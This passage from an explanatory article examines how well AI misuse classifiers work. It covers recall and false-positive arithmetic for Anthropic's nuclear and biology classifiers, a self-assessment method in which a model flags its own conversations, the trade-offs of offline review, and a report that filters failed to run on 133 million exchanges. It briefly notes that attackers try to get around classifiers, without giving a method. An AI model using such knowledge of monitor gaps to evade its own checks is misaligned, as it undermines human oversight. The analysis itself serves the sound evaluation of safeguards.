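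These tests are useful because real attackers also try to get around classifiers, but the tests don't measure the share of harmful requests that classifiers miss in ordinary use. The 99% figure from July is even narrower because it covers only one technique, which Anthropic had just trained the classifier to block.

Anthropic has published a detection rate for another classifier. In preliminary tests of a system for recognising conversations about nuclear weapons, Anthropic measured a recall of 94.8% with no false positives. It gave the overall accuracy as 96.2%. If all the errors were misses, the share h of harmful conversations in the test follows from:

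h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

This gives an h of about 73%. Such a test is a poor guide to the false alarms to expect among real users, because nearly all of them are harmless and the test conversations were synthetic. Still, the results cover both kinds of error, so readers can see what the developer gained and gave up. The same two figures for the biology classifier before and after August would show how much of the 85% came from getting better at telling harmful content from harmless content.

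### Self-assessment and review after the fact

A classifier that is unsuitable for blocking may still be useful for finding conversations to review more closely. For example, in a self-assessment method from October 2026, a model checks its own conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of those that the stronger classifier treats as high priority.

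Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the stronger classifier is always right. These would be the results for 100,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,077 | 98,923 | 100,000 |

Only about 7% of the flags are correct, by the precision formula from the first section. If the system blocked every flagged conversation, it would interrupt 999 harmless users to stop 78 harmful ones. It would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for half its flags to be correct at the same recall.

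Offline review happens after the conversation, so a false flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. A reviewer who read conversations at random would find one harmful case in every 1,000, compared with about one in 14 among the flagged conversations. A stronger classifier could also check the 1,077 flagged conversations before human reviewers do. It would skip almost 99% of the total, and the reviewers would have far fewer to read.

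The main drawback of reviewing conversations afterward is delay. A review can lead to a closed account or a better classifier, but it can't take back an answer that somebody has already used. Review is therefore better suited to misuse that builds up over many conversations than to cases where a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

The 78% also measures agreement with a stronger classifier rather than accuracy. As with the keyword labels and Perspective scores in earlier sections, copying the stronger classifier's mistakes raises the score for self-assessment. Some of the apparent false positives may be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

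Even in offline review, a 1% false-positive rate produces more flags than people can read if the number of exchanges is large enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers for blocking biological weapons content failed to run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. If nearly all of those exchanges were harmless, a check with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 1.3 million of them. Reading those false flags at one minute each would take more than 22,000 hours.
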